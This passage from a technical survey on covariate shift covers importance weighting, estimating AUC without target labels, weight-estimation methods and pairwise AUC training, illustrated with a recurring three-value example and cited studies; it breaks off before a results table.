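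Reweighting also makes comparisons between populations fairer. A biomarker can look better in one hospital than another just because the patients there are easier to tell apart. When Liu and colleagues weighted the patients in one trial to match those in the other, the difference between the two AUCs shrank.

### Using predictions to reduce the noise

Unlabelled target cases can help correct the AUC estimate as well as supply weights. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, by Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), starts from the weighted AUC of the labelled cases. It then computes two more AUCs using a model's predicted labels in place of the actual ones, one for the population of interest and one for the weighted labelled cases. The difference between these two shows how unrepresentative the labelled sample happens to be, and the method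 adds a suitable multiple of it to the first estimate.

The predictions need not be good, because in large samples the right multiple makes the corrected estimate at least as precise as the weighted one. If the predictions are useless, that multiple is close to zero. Even the classifier under test can supply the predictions. This would not work for estimating its mean squared error, because a classifier's error measured against its own predictions is always zero.

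Zou and colleagues give versions for the labelled population, the unlabelled population and the two combined. They simulated the combined version under covariate shift, with 50,000 cases in each of 2,500 runs. The confidence intervals contained the true AUC about as often as they should. Predictions from a random forest that used all the inputs improved precision almost as much as the true probabilities did, while random predictions did not improve it. Every case had a known 20% to 80% chance of being labelled, so no labelled case was weighted more than four times as heavily as another. The weights can vary much more than this in a real shift.

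### Estimating AUC from recalibrated scores

Another approach starts from the target scores. If we knew that a target case with a certain score had a 30% chance of being positive, we could count it as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative. Doing this for every case gives expected true and false positive rates at each threshold, and from those an expected AUC.

The classifier's own probabilities are unsuitable for measuring how much of a drop in AUC is bad ranking, because they always rise with the score and so always imply that the ranking is right. In the three-value example, they give an estimated target AUC of about 0.625, but the true value is 0.422.

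*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki et al., 2024) recalibrates the scores first. Its method, PAPE (Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation), trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and derives importance weights from it. It then uses the weighted source labels to estimate the probability of a positive label at each score in the target. The weights matter because the mix of inputs that share a score can change between source and target. Suppose two kinds of case have the same score but true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. If the first kind makes up 90% of cases with that score in the source and 10% in the target, the score corresponds to a probability of 0.14 in the source and 0.46 in the target.

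Recalibration usually keeps the order of the scores, but PAPE can use a mapping of any shape, because it never changes the classifier's actual decisions. For measuring bad ranking, this freedom is essential. With unlimited data, the estimates for the three-value example would be:

| method | estimated target AUC |
|---|---|
| unweighted source pairs | 0.651 |
| the classifier's own probabilities | 0.625 |
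| weighted recalibration that cannot reverse the order | 0.546 |
| weighted recalibration of any shape | 0.422 |
| weighted source pairs | 0.422 |

The third method must give x = 2 at least as high a probability as x = 1, so it assigns both the average, 0.45. It can therefore show that the classifier fails to separate the two values, but not that it ranks them in the wrong order.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, using five prediction tasks, 50 states and five kinds of classifier. They trained the classifiers on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods on labelled data from 2016, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. They excluded cases with too little data or a 2016 AUC below 0.5, which left 959 combinations of dataset and classifier and 36,557 batches. PAPE estimated AUC, accuracy and F1 (which combines precision with the share of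 positives found) better than every other method they tested.

The theory is weaker for AUC than for accuracy. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy cannot exceed the remaining calibration error on the target. The proof covers only measures that average over single cases, so it does not apply to AUC, which averages over pairs. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compared several label-free estimators on synthetic data under covariate shift. Simply averaging the classifier's confidence often beat more complex methods, but the best estimator depended heavily on the situation.

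All these methods fail if the label rule has changed, but some weaker assumptions still allow an estimate. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, by Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), separates group features, such as age, from other inputs, such as symptoms. The age distribution and the rate of disease at each age may both change, but the distribution of symptoms among patients of the same age and disease status must not. If symptoms also provide information about the disease that age doesn't, labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the target ROC curve and AUC. This requires a model of how the age and disease distributions changed, and errors in that model would carry over to the estimate.

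### Did the inputs change, or the label rule?

With labelled cases from the source and target populations, we can check whether the label rule changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the classifier's errors on inputs that are common in both populations. It defines a shared distribution whose density at x is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the source and target densities. The shared density is large only where p and q are both large.

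The weights come from a second classifier trained to tell source cases from target cases. When the source and target samples are the same size, each source case gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target case gets its estimated probability of coming from the source. These weights never exceed 1, whereas importance weights have no upper limit.

The rise in average loss from source to target then has three terms:

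1. the change when source cases are reweighted to the shared distribution, with source labels
2. the change when target labels replace source labels on the shared distribution
3. the change from the shared distribution to the full target, with target labels

The first and third terms measure the effect of changed inputs. The first is large if difficult cases that were already common in the source have become more common, and the third is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source. A large second term suggests that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

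In the three-value example, suppose the classifier labels a case positive when its fitted probability is above one half. It is wrong for 20%, 60% and 70% of cases at x = 0, 1 and 2, so its error rate is 43% in the source and 60.5% in the target. The shared distribution has about 21%, 58% and 21% of cases at the three values, which gives an error rate of 53.7%. The three terms are 10.7, 0 and 6.8 percentage points, and the middle term is zero because the label rule did not change.

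The decomposition correctly attributes the whole rise in error to the inputs, but it does not separate the effect of harder cases from that of bad fit. The error rate of a classifier that used η(x) would have risen from 30% to 33.5%, so most of the 17.5-point rise was avoidable. We can therefore use the decomposition to check whether covariate shift is a reasonable assumption, but we still need a reference model to find the regret.

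Cai and colleagues work with average losses. We can apply the same three steps to AUC if we weight each pair by the product of its two examples' weights, but their confidence interval formulas would not apply directly.

In the experiments on predicting employment from census data, different terms called for different remedies. A classifier trained in West Virginia without data on education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Much of the drop came from the second term. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

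Cai and colleagues also trained a classifier only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The third term was the largest, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, the first term was larger than before, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

### Testing whether misspecification matters

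The econometrician Halbert White proposed a test for misspecification in 1981 that needs no target data. For least-squares regression, Wen and colleagues describe the test as fitting the model to the data twice, once with equal weights and once with some other fixed weights. If the model is well-specified, both fits approach the same parameters as the sample grows, so a difference too large to be chance indicates misspecification.

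The same logic applies to logistic regression. In the three-value example, weighting the source data to match the target changes the slope from positive to negative. If the model included an x² term, the weighted and unweighted fits would agree.

A significant difference does not always mean bad ranking. If η(x) always rises with a single input, both slopes will be positive and give the right order, even if they differ.

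White's test depends on which weights we choose. Wen and colleagues instead search a set of possible shifts for the most harmful one. They build the weights, which average 1, from smooth bumps centred on the training inputs, and narrower bumps allow more abrupt shifts. Within the same model family, they then compare the ordinary fit with a robust fit that minimizes the highest loss any allowed weights can produce.

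If one set of parameters were best under every allowed shift, the ordinary fit would also be best under every shift, so its worst-case loss would equal the robust fit's. If the ordinary fit's worst-case loss is higher, then no single fit is best for all the shifts, and reweighting could help with at least some of them.

Suppose the allowed shifts in the three-value example are all the mixtures of the source and target distributions. The worst-case average log loss (the loss that logistic regression minimizes) is 0.76 for the ordinary fit and about 0.68 for the robust fit. But the robust fit has a slightly negative slope, which reverses the ranking. Its AUC is 0.578 in the target and 0.349 in the source. The test correctly detects that the straight line is inadequate, but the robust line doesn't fix the ranking problem.

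A negative result, meaning equal worst-case losses, does not prove that one fit is best under every allowed shift. If the most harmful weights are equal or very nearly so, the ordinary fit would also be the robust one, even if other shifts called for different parameters. Wen and colleagues consider such cases contrived and never met one in their experiments. A negative result also does not rule out problems under shifts outside the chosen set, and with a small sample the test may miss a real difference.

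They tried the test on eight classification datasets, a dataset on cars' fuel consumption with records from three cities, and the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. With linear models, they found a significant difference only for the fuel data and the classification dataset on liver disorders. With a more flexible model, neither difference was significant. They conclude that changing the model can be a good alternative to correcting for the shift.

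These results depend on how abrupt the allowed shifts are. Wen and colleagues chose a medium setting because the test would have found no problem in any dataset at a weak setting, and a problem in every dataset at a strong one. Anyone using the test therefore has to decide beforehand which shifts are plausible.

The test predicted where reweighting would help. Training with weights lowered the loss on shifted test sets for the liver and fuel data. It did not significantly improve the loss on the datasets where the linear model had done relatively well, and in some cases it increased the loss.

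## Reweighting the training examples

Reweighting makes each source example count in proportion to the importance weight of its input. In the three-value example, the weights are 0.22, 1 and 4.5 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A source sample with 450, 450 and 100 cases at those values therefore trains the model as if it had 100, 450 and 450, which is the target's mix. This requires target inputs but no target labels.

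### From source loss to target loss

Training chooses the parameters β with the lowest average loss. Let L(x, β) be the expected loss at input x, averaged over the labels that cases with this input can have, and let p_S and p_T be the source and target densities. Then

average target loss = Σ p_T(x) · L(x, β) = Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · L(x, β)

and the last sum is the average source loss with every case weighted by w(x). (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) Covariate shift makes L(x, β) the same function in both populations, because the labels at a given x have the same probabilities in both. Overlap lets us divide by p_S(x). *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* points out that some classical statistical problems have the same structure. In *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026), one example is missing data, where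 the complete records are the source and the whole population is the target. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) uses importance weights to correct models that fill in the gaps.

Shimodaira's (2000) weighted maximum likelihood minimizes the weighted sum of the log losses over the source sample. As the sample grows, the fit approaches β*, the member of the model family with the lowest loss on the target. Ordinary maximum likelihood instead approaches the member with the lowest loss on the source. If the model is well specified, the two members are the same, and the unweighted fit is more precise.

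In the three-value example, weighting the training examples gives the same line as refitting to the target, with a slope of −0.32 instead of 0.77. The target AUC rises from 0.422 to 0.578, still below the best possible 0.670.

This model cannot close the rest of the gap. With one input and one slope, logistic regression can only rank the three values in increasing order, in decreasing order or all equal, which gives target AUCs of 0.422, 0.578 and 0.5 respectively. Weighting finds the best of these, 0.578, but it cannot produce the correct order, 1, 2, 0, because it changes only the fitted coefficients and not the form of the model.

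Weighted likelihood also favors the model with the lowest weighted loss, which may not be the one that ranks cases best. In the earlier example with two inputs, refitting to the target lowered the loss but spoiled a perfect ranking, and exact importance weights would have done the same. The next section covers weighting pairs of cases, which addresses ranking directly.

### How precise the weighted fit is

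Shimodaira also derived how much the weighted estimate varies from sample to sample. For n source examples, it is approximately normal around β* with variance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, where

- H is the average curvature (second derivative) of the loss on the target at β*
- G is the source average of w(x)² times the gradient of the loss multiplied by its own transpose, also at β*

The formula follows from how the average weighted gradient behaves near β*. The fitted parameters make this average zero, but at β* it is a random error with variance G/n. H measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, so they must move by H⁻¹ times the error to cancel it. Multiplying a random vector by H⁻¹ multiplies its variance by H⁻¹ on both sides, so the variance of the estimate is H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n. The estimate is therefore less precise when the loss is flat (small H) or when the weights are large, because G contains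 the squared weights.

The formula gives a standard error of about 4.5/√n for the weighted slope in the three-value example. With 1,000 source examples, the standard error is 0.14, so an estimate of the −0.32 slope would almost always have the right sign. With 200 examples, only about 20 of them at x = 2, the standard error is 0.32, and about one sample in six would give a positive slope and therefore the old ranking.

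The *effective sample size* summarizes this loss of precision in one number:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 1,000 source examples in the expected proportions, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,497, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,497, or about 400. This is only a rule of thumb, because the amount of information lost by weighting depends on what we estimate. For estimating the slope, 1,000 weighted source examples are as informative as about 480 labelled target examples.

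Ge and colleagues prove a finite-sample version of Shimodaira's large-sample result. With high probability, the weighted fit's target loss exceeds that of β* by at most a constant times Tr(GH⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The trace adds up the variance of the estimated parameters, weighted by how much an error in each one raises the target loss. In the three-value example it is about 4.4, compared with 2.0 for training on labelled target cases, so the weighted fit needs about 2.2 times as many examples. The bound covers only the excess over the loss of β*, which in this example is itself about 0.05 higher than the loss of η(x) at any sample size.

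This guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds some limit W, and the sample size at which it starts to apply depends on W. Their result for unweighted fitting of well-specified models needs no such limit. The assumption rules out some ordinary shifts. For example, if the inputs are normally distributed and only their mean changes, the weights grow without limit in the direction of the change.

Ge and colleagues also prove that weighted likelihood is optimal up to a constant factor, but only for the source and target distributions, label rules and model family they construct for the proof. Their optimality result for well-specified models covers any distributions that meet some general conditions. When a model is misspecified in practice, we know that weighting approaches the best member of the family, but not whether it does so as efficiently as possible.

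### Estimating the weights

So far we have assumed that the weights are known. In practice we have a sample of inputs from each population and must estimate the ratio of their densities. The usual methods estimate this ratio directly instead of estimating each density and dividing. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, warn that estimating the densities separately tends to perform poorly, because density estimation is hard when there are many input variables. A small error in a small denominator can also become a large error in the weight.

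**A source-versus-target classifier.** We pool the inputs, label each one by its origin, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a case comes from the target. Bayes' theorem then gives

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · P(target | x) / P(source | x)

where n_S and n_T are the sample sizes. With 1,000 cases from each population in the three-value example, the pool contains 450 source cases and 100 target cases at x = 0. The odds that such a case comes from the target are 100/450 = 0.22, which is the weight. An advantage of this method is that ordinary cross-validation can choose the classifier, since we know the origin of every case.

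**Kernel mean matching.** This method, by Huang and colleagues, computes one weight for each source example and no weight function. It chooses weights that make the weighted source sample resemble the target sample in the averages of a great many nonlinear features at once. A kernel K(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are, makes it unnecessary to compute the features. The weights minimize

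½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ wᵢ κᵢ

where κᵢ is n_S/n_T times the summed similarity of source example i to all the target cases. The second term raises the weight of source examples that lie near many target cases. The first keeps several neighbouring source examples from all getting a high weight for the same target cases. Further constraints keep each weight between 0 and a limit B and the average weight close to 1.

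The 2026 paper on minimum Wasserstein distance cites a 2012 result by Yu and Szepesvári that weighting by kernel mean matching converges faster than plug-in regression, which uses a fitted regression instead of weights. But the kernel's width and B, the upper bound on the weights, are hard to choose. Kernel mean matching also gives no weights for new inputs, so we cannot test it on held-out cases.

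In **KLIEP** (the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure), Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues model the weight function as a sum of bell-shaped curves with non-negative heights, centred on target inputs, where the weights are likely to be large. They choose the heights that maximize the average log weight of the target cases while keeping the average weight of the source cases at 1. This constraint prevents us from increasing every weight indefinitely. A higher weight in one region requires lower weights elsewhere, so the method puts high weights where target cases are common and source cases are rare. If each of the three values in our example has its own weight, the solution is exactly 0.22, 1 and 4.5.

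The width of the curves greatly affects the estimated weights. In a one-input example, Sugiyama and colleagues found that narrow curves made the weights fluctuate strongly and wide curves smoothed them too much. One can choose the width by cross-validation on the target inputs, which works even with few source examples as long as there are many target inputs.

**Least-squares fitting.** Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama proposed in 2009 to minimize the average squared difference between the estimated weight ŵ(x) and the true one over the source. The true weight is unknown, but it enters this criterion only through the source average of w(x) · ŵ(x), which the weighting identity turns into the target average of ŵ(x). We can therefore minimize

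½ · (source average of ŵ²) − (target average of ŵ)

which needs only the two samples of inputs. If ŵ is a sum of fixed curves, the solution comes from a single system of linear equations, so this method is fast. It can produce negative weights, which we then set to zero.

### When a few weights are very large

Suppose the source and target are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are k standard deviations apart. The source average of w² is then exp(k²), so the effective sample size is n/exp(k²) for large n. With 10,000 source examples, the effective sample size is about 3,700 when k = 1, 183 when k = 2, and only about one when k = 3.

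Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) show how this limits what we can guarantee. For a classifier fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1 and no weight above W, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2W log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

Here E[w²] is the average squared weight over the source distribution. Since the weights average 1, n/E[w²] is the effective sample size in a large sample, so the last term is the usual sampling error with n replaced by that number. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 in the three-value example, the margin is 0.13, compared with 0.08 without shift. A classifier chosen from a large family after seeing the data needs a wider margin.

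Cortes and colleagues also give a bound for weights with no upper limit, if E[w²] is finite. Its margin shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so reducing it to a tenth takes about 460 times as much data instead of 100. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses how to estimate such weights.

The most common partial remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, every example has weight 1, and λ = 1 gives the full correction. Zhang and colleagues derive the large-sample distribution of the flattened fit for linear regression. Its variance involves the source average of w^(2λ), so a smaller λ usually makes the fit more stable. But with a misspecified model, any λ below 1 may move the fit away from β*, and more data will not correct this error.

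For a ranking, part of the correction can be worth nothing. These are the results for the three-value example with unlimited data:

| λ | weights at x = 0, 1, 2 | effective sample size | slope | target AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.422 |
| 0.5 | 0.47, 1, 2.12 | 76% | 0.20 | 0.422 |
| 0.8 | 0.30, 1, 3.33 | 53% | −0.12 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0.22, 1, 4.5 | 40% | −0.32 | 0.578 |

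The slope changes sign at λ ≈ 0.69. Below that, flattened weights improve the predicted probabilities but don't change the ranking. Flattening the weights from λ = 1 to 0.8 also makes the sign less reliable, because it reduces the standard error of the slope by about 12% but shrinks the slope itself by more than 60%. With 200 source examples, the slope would be negative in about 84% of samples at λ = 1 and 67% at λ = 0.8.

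*Relative weights*, which Yamada and colleagues proposed in 2011, set an upper limit instead. They compare the target with a mixture of the two populations:

relative weight = p_T(x) / [α · p_T(x) + (1 − α) · p_S(x)]

This weight is at most 1/α, even where the source density is zero. In the three-value example, α = 0.1 reduces the largest weight from 4.5 to 3.3, but the slope is still negative. With α = 0.5, the weights are 0.36, 1 and 1.64, and the slope is positive again. A third option is to clip the weights, replacing any weight above a chosen limit with that limit. All three methods reduce variance by correcting less, so we need a way to decide how much to correct.

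### Choosing how strongly to correct

Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable for this choice because it measures the loss on held-out source data, so it favours whatever fits the source. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) multiplies the loss on each held-out example by its importance weight. If we hold out one example at a time, the expected result equals the target loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the weighting identity to the held-out example, so it works for any loss function and any training method, but it assumes that the weights are known.

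They tested this by fitting a straight line to the curve sin(πx)/(πx). The 150 source inputs were centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target inputs on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. This shift is severe, with a largest possible weight of about 29 and an effective sample size of around 10. Over 1,000 repetitions, they chose λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| how they chose λ | average squared error on the target |
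|---|---|
| lowest actual target error | 0.069 |
| importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 |
| ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 |

Label noise accounts for 0.0625 of each figure, so weighted cross-validation came close to the best possible choice. Estimating the two densities from data, with 100 unlabelled target inputs, increased the errors only slightly.

The weighted validation loss is noisy when a few held-out examples have very large weights. We also can't use it to choose a method of estimating the weights, because we need the weights to compute it. If the aim is a good ranking, the weighted AUC from the previous section is a better criterion than the weighted loss. On a large held-out sample from the three-value example, the weighted AUC would be 0.422 for every λ below 0.69 and 0.578 for every λ above.

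Zhang and colleagues average over several values of λ instead of choosing one. They fit a linear regression for each λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and combine the 11 sets of coefficients, using non-negative shares that add up to 1. They choose the shares to minimize the squared distance on the target between the combined predictions and those of the fully weighted fit, plus a penalty for variance. The fully weighted fit is noisy but approximately unbiased.

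The user does not have to know in advance whether the model is misspecified. If it is, the combination does as well in large samples as the best possible choice of shares. If the model is well-specified, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the shares towards the unweighted fit.

In the main simulation, the true function of six inputs included cubic terms and an interaction, which the linear model left out. Zhang and colleagues used 50 to 200 source examples and 1,000 unlabelled target inputs, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The averaged fit was competitive throughout. The unweighted fit did particularly well when the source sample was small and the labels were noisy, and stronger correction helped more as the noise decreased. The effective sample size helps explain this. It is about 15% of the source sample under the milder shift and 9% under the stronger one, so weighting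 reduces 50 source examples to the equivalent of roughly seven or five, and the model has seven coefficients to estimate.

They then predicted US birth weights, with 2016 records as the source and 2024 records as the target. The table shows how far each method's average squared error was above that of the best method in each repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

| source examples | averaged over λ | λ from weighted cross-validation | unweighted | fully weighted |
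|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.031 | 1.100 | 1.117 | 1.423 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.349 |
| 150 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| 200 | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

Averaging did best at every sample size, and full weighting did worse than no weighting at all. Clipping the largest tenth of the weights hardly helped. But the differences are small in absolute terms. With 200 examples, the averaged and fully weighted fits differ by about 0.0005 squared kilograms, whereas a prediction off by 400 grams has a squared error of 0.16. The method is also limited to linear models and squared error, so it offers no guarantee for a classifier's ranking.

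### When the weight model is wrong

The model for the weights can be misspecified too. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues prove that KLIEP, with a fixed set of curves, converges to the weight function in its family that is closest to the true one. If the family does not contain the true weights, KLIEP will not recover them even with more data.

Suppose 25%, 50% and 25% of source cases have x = 0, 1 and 2, and the target shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The true weights are 1.6, 0.4 and 1.6. A source-versus-target logistic regression that is linear in x can only produce weights that rise with x, fall with x or stay constant. Because the shift is symmetric, the fitted slope is zero, so the regression gives every case a weight of 1 and leaves the shift uncorrected.

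We can detect this without labels by comparing the weighted source inputs with the target inputs. The average of x is 1 in both, but x = 1 makes up 50% of the weighted source and only 20% of the target. Adding x² to the weight model would fix this. The original three-value example doesn't need this term, because the logarithms of the true weights are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, which lie on a straight line. This shows that a model form can be right for the weights even when it is wrong for the labels.

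### When the source lacks some inputs

If the source in the three-value example contained only x = 0 and x = 1, no weights could correct the ranking. The model would fit both values perfectly, so changing their weights would not change the fit. It would still extrapolate to a probability of 0.9 at x = 2, where the true probability is 0.3, and the target AUC would again be 0.422.

The effective sample size can't be used to detect this problem. If the source is split evenly between the two values, their weights are 0.2 and 0.9, and the effective sample size is 71%, much higher than the 40% we had when x = 2 was merely rare. The average weight is a better check. It should be 1, but here it is 0.55, the share of the target that the source covers. This check doesn't work with methods such as KLIEP, which force the average to be 1.

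A source-versus-target classifier can help find the problem, since it will assign cases with x = 2 a probability near 1 of coming from the target. To fix it, we need labelled examples with those inputs or another way to rank these cases. Relative weights and clipping keep the weights finite but add no information about the region missing from the source data.

### When irrelevant inputs shift

The distribution of an input can change between source and target even when that input is unrelated to the label. Weighting for such a change corrects no error but still reduces the effective sample size. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate this reduction in a simple model where the source inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only one affects the label. In the target, input j has density 1 + τⱼ(2xⱼ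 − 1), so τⱼ measures how strongly that input shifts.

For the simplest classifier, which gives every case the same score, the expected excess loss in large samples is proportional to 1/n. Each irrelevant input multiplies this loss by 1 + τⱼ²/3, which is also the source average of that input's squared weight. With τⱼ = 0.9, the factor is 1.27. Ten such inputs multiply the loss by about 11, so we would need about 11 times as many source examples to compensate. Leaving out the weights doesn't solve the problem if the relevant input has also shifted, because the unweighted fit then has an excess loss that remains however large n is.

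Jiao and colleagues therefore compute the weights from fewer variables. They first train a representation, a short list of numbers computed from the inputs, to keep the information that predicts the label in the source data. They then train a source-versus-target classifier on the representation and use the resulting weights to fit the final model. Each representation's weight is the average of the original weights of the source cases that share it. Averaging removes the variation due to irrelevant inputs without changing the expected target loss.

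Having fewer variables also makes the weights easier to estimate. Suppose there are 20 inputs, a representation of two numbers, and functions with smoothness index 2 (roughly, a well-behaved first derivative). Under the smoothness conditions that Jiao and colleagues assume, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving their bound on the excess loss takes about eight times as much data with weights from the representation and about 4,000 times as much with weights from all 20 inputs. Both figures come from upper bounds, so the actual excess loss may shrink faster.

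The representation must keep everything in the inputs that is relevant to the label. If it drops something relevant that has also shifted, the probability of the label given the representation can differ between source and target, in which case the problem is no longer covariate shift.

Jiao and colleagues compared four versions of the method on six datasets, averaging accuracy over ten runs. On simulated crescent-shaped classes embedded in a larger number of inputs, weights from the representation gave 91.1% accuracy. The same kind of representation gave 84.8% without weights and 81.6% with weights from the original inputs, so weighting from the original inputs reduced accuracy there. Weights from the representation did best on all six datasets, by 0.6 to about 8 percentage points over the next best version. But when they started from networks already trained on a large image collection,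 ordinary training without weights was more accurate on three of four sets of photographs.

### When the label rule has changed after all

Weighting relies on the source labels and makes them count most where the target has most of its cases. If the label rule changed there, the correction can do more harm than the shift. Suppose η(2) in the three-value example rises from 0.3 in the source to 0.8 in the target. The right order in the target is now 2, 1, 0, which the unweighted classifier already gives, with an AUC of 0.688. Reweighting reverses this order and lowers the AUC to 0.312.

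The usual checks would not reveal this error. The weights are correct, the weighted source inputs match the target inputs, and the effective sample size is still 40%. The weighted AUC on held-out source cases would be higher for the reweighted classifier, 0.578 to 0.422, because it is computed from the same outdated labels. We need labelled target cases to find the error, and the most useful ones are at inputs with large weights. Here, 50 labelled cases at x = 2 would be enough, since we would expect about 15 positives under the old rule and 40 under the new one.

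## Reweighting for AUC and in neural networks

Weighting single examples leads to the model with the lowest loss on the target, which may not be the model that ranks the target best. Weighting pairs of examples optimizes the ranking directly but is less precise. Separately, the weights can have almost no effect on a neural network that fits its training data perfectly.

### The lowest loss and the best order

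In the three-value example, the line with the lowest target loss also ranks the target as well as any line can. But in the earlier example with two inputs, the logistic regression with the lowest target loss wrongly ranks (1, 0) above (0, 2), and its AUC is 0.713. A logistic regression with equal coefficients would rank all four of the target's inputs correctly and give an AUC of 0.738.

Log loss penalizes wrong probabilities whether or not they change the ranking. A larger coefficient for the second input would make the probability at (0, 4), the riskiest case, too high. The fit therefore keeps the coefficient small, which wrongly ranks (0, 2) just below (1, 0). This mistake adds little to the loss because the fitted probabilities, 0.50 for (1, 0) and 0.46 for (0, 2), are not far from the true values of 0.5 and 0.6.

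Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift*, write that ordinary importance weighting "cannot maximize the AUC". That is too strong for a well-specified model, because the weighted fit approaches η(x) and therefore the best ranking. With a misspecified model, however, importance weighting can fail to maximize the AUC.

### Weighting pairs

To train for the target AUC, we need the target's positive-negative pairs, but we have labels only in the source. Let π_S and π_T be the shares of positives in the source and target. By Bayes' theorem, the density of x among target positives is η(x) · p_T(x)/π_T. Covariate shift keeps η(x) the same, and p_T(x) = w(x) · p_S(x), so this density equals the density among source positives multiplied by w(x) · π_S/π_T. The same steps for negatives give w(x) · (1 − π_S)/(1 − π_T). For any function f of a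 positive and a negative, it follows that

target average of f(x⁺, x⁻) = [π_S(1 − π_S) / (π_T(1 − π_T))] · source average of w(x⁺) · w(x⁻) · f(x⁺, x⁻)

We weight each pair by the product of its two examples' weights, as we did when we estimated the target AUC. In the three-value example, pairs with a positive at x = 1 and a negative at x = 2 make up 7.9% of the positive-negative pairs in the source. Each has weight 1 × 4.5, and the factor in square brackets is 0.97, so they make up 34.8% of the positive-negative pairs in the target.

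If f counts misordered pairs, its average is 1 minus the AUC. Gradient descent cannot minimize this count, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every pair in the same order. Kumagai and colleagues use a smooth substitute, σ(s(x⁻) − s(x⁺)), where s is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to 0 when the positive example x⁺ scores far above the negative example x⁻, ½ when they tie, and close to 1 when x⁺ scores far below x⁻.

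With a misspecified model, the choice of substitute loss matters as much as the switch to pairs. In the two-input example, the logarithmic pair loss log(1 + exp(s(x⁻) − s(x⁺))) gives almost the same coefficients as the ordinary log loss, so the order is as wrong as before. This loss still depends on how far apart the scores are, and the linear model cannot get all the distances right. The sigmoid loss has an upper limit of 1 and approaches the count of misordered pairs as the scores grow, so the correct order gives the lowest loss. However, it is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution.

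### Training without negative labels

Kumagai and colleagues also do without labelled negatives, which can be hard to obtain. In computer security, for example, public blocklists supply malicious cases, but privacy rules often prevent access to benign ones, and identifying benign cases in unlabelled data takes expertise.

The method compares positives with unlabelled cases instead. A share π of the unlabelled cases are themselves positive, and a random positive outranks another random positive half the time. A positive therefore outranks a random unlabelled case with probability π/2 + (1 − π) · AUC, which increases with the AUC. In the target of the three-value example, this probability is 0.455 for the original ranking and 0.545 for the reversed one.

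The argument also works with weights and the sigmoid loss. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, two positives compared in both directions always contribute the product of their weights, whatever their scores. Pairs of positives therefore add only a constant to the loss. The shares of positives appear only in that constant and in an overall factor, so we can ignore them and minimize the average of

w(x⁺) · w(x) · σ(s(x) − s(x⁺))

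over source positives x⁺ and unlabelled source cases x. We can also draw x from the target, in which case it needs no weight and the expression becomes w(x⁺) · σ(s(x) − s(x⁺)). Kumagai and colleagues combine the two versions in proportions β and 1 − β, and choose β on validation data.

The labelled positives must be a random sample of the source's positives. Blocklists may not meet this condition, because they tend to contain well-known kinds of attack. A follow-up paper, *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026), corrects this bias by weighting each labelled positive by its probability of being positive divided by its probability of being labelled. The probability of being positive might come from several annotators' votes. It can be systematically too high or too low without changing the best ranking, as long as it orders the cases correctly. This method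 doesn't correct for covariate shift, so a blocklist used on a shifted population would need both corrections.

### Results on six datasets

Kumagai and colleagues tested their method on four image datasets and two tabular ones. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the task was to rank odd digits above even ones. The digits 0 to 3 made up 90% of the source and 10% of the target. Training used 50 labelled positives and 3,000 unlabelled cases each from the source and the target. Positives made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the unlabelled data. The table gives target AUCs averaged over these three shares, with ten runs for each share.

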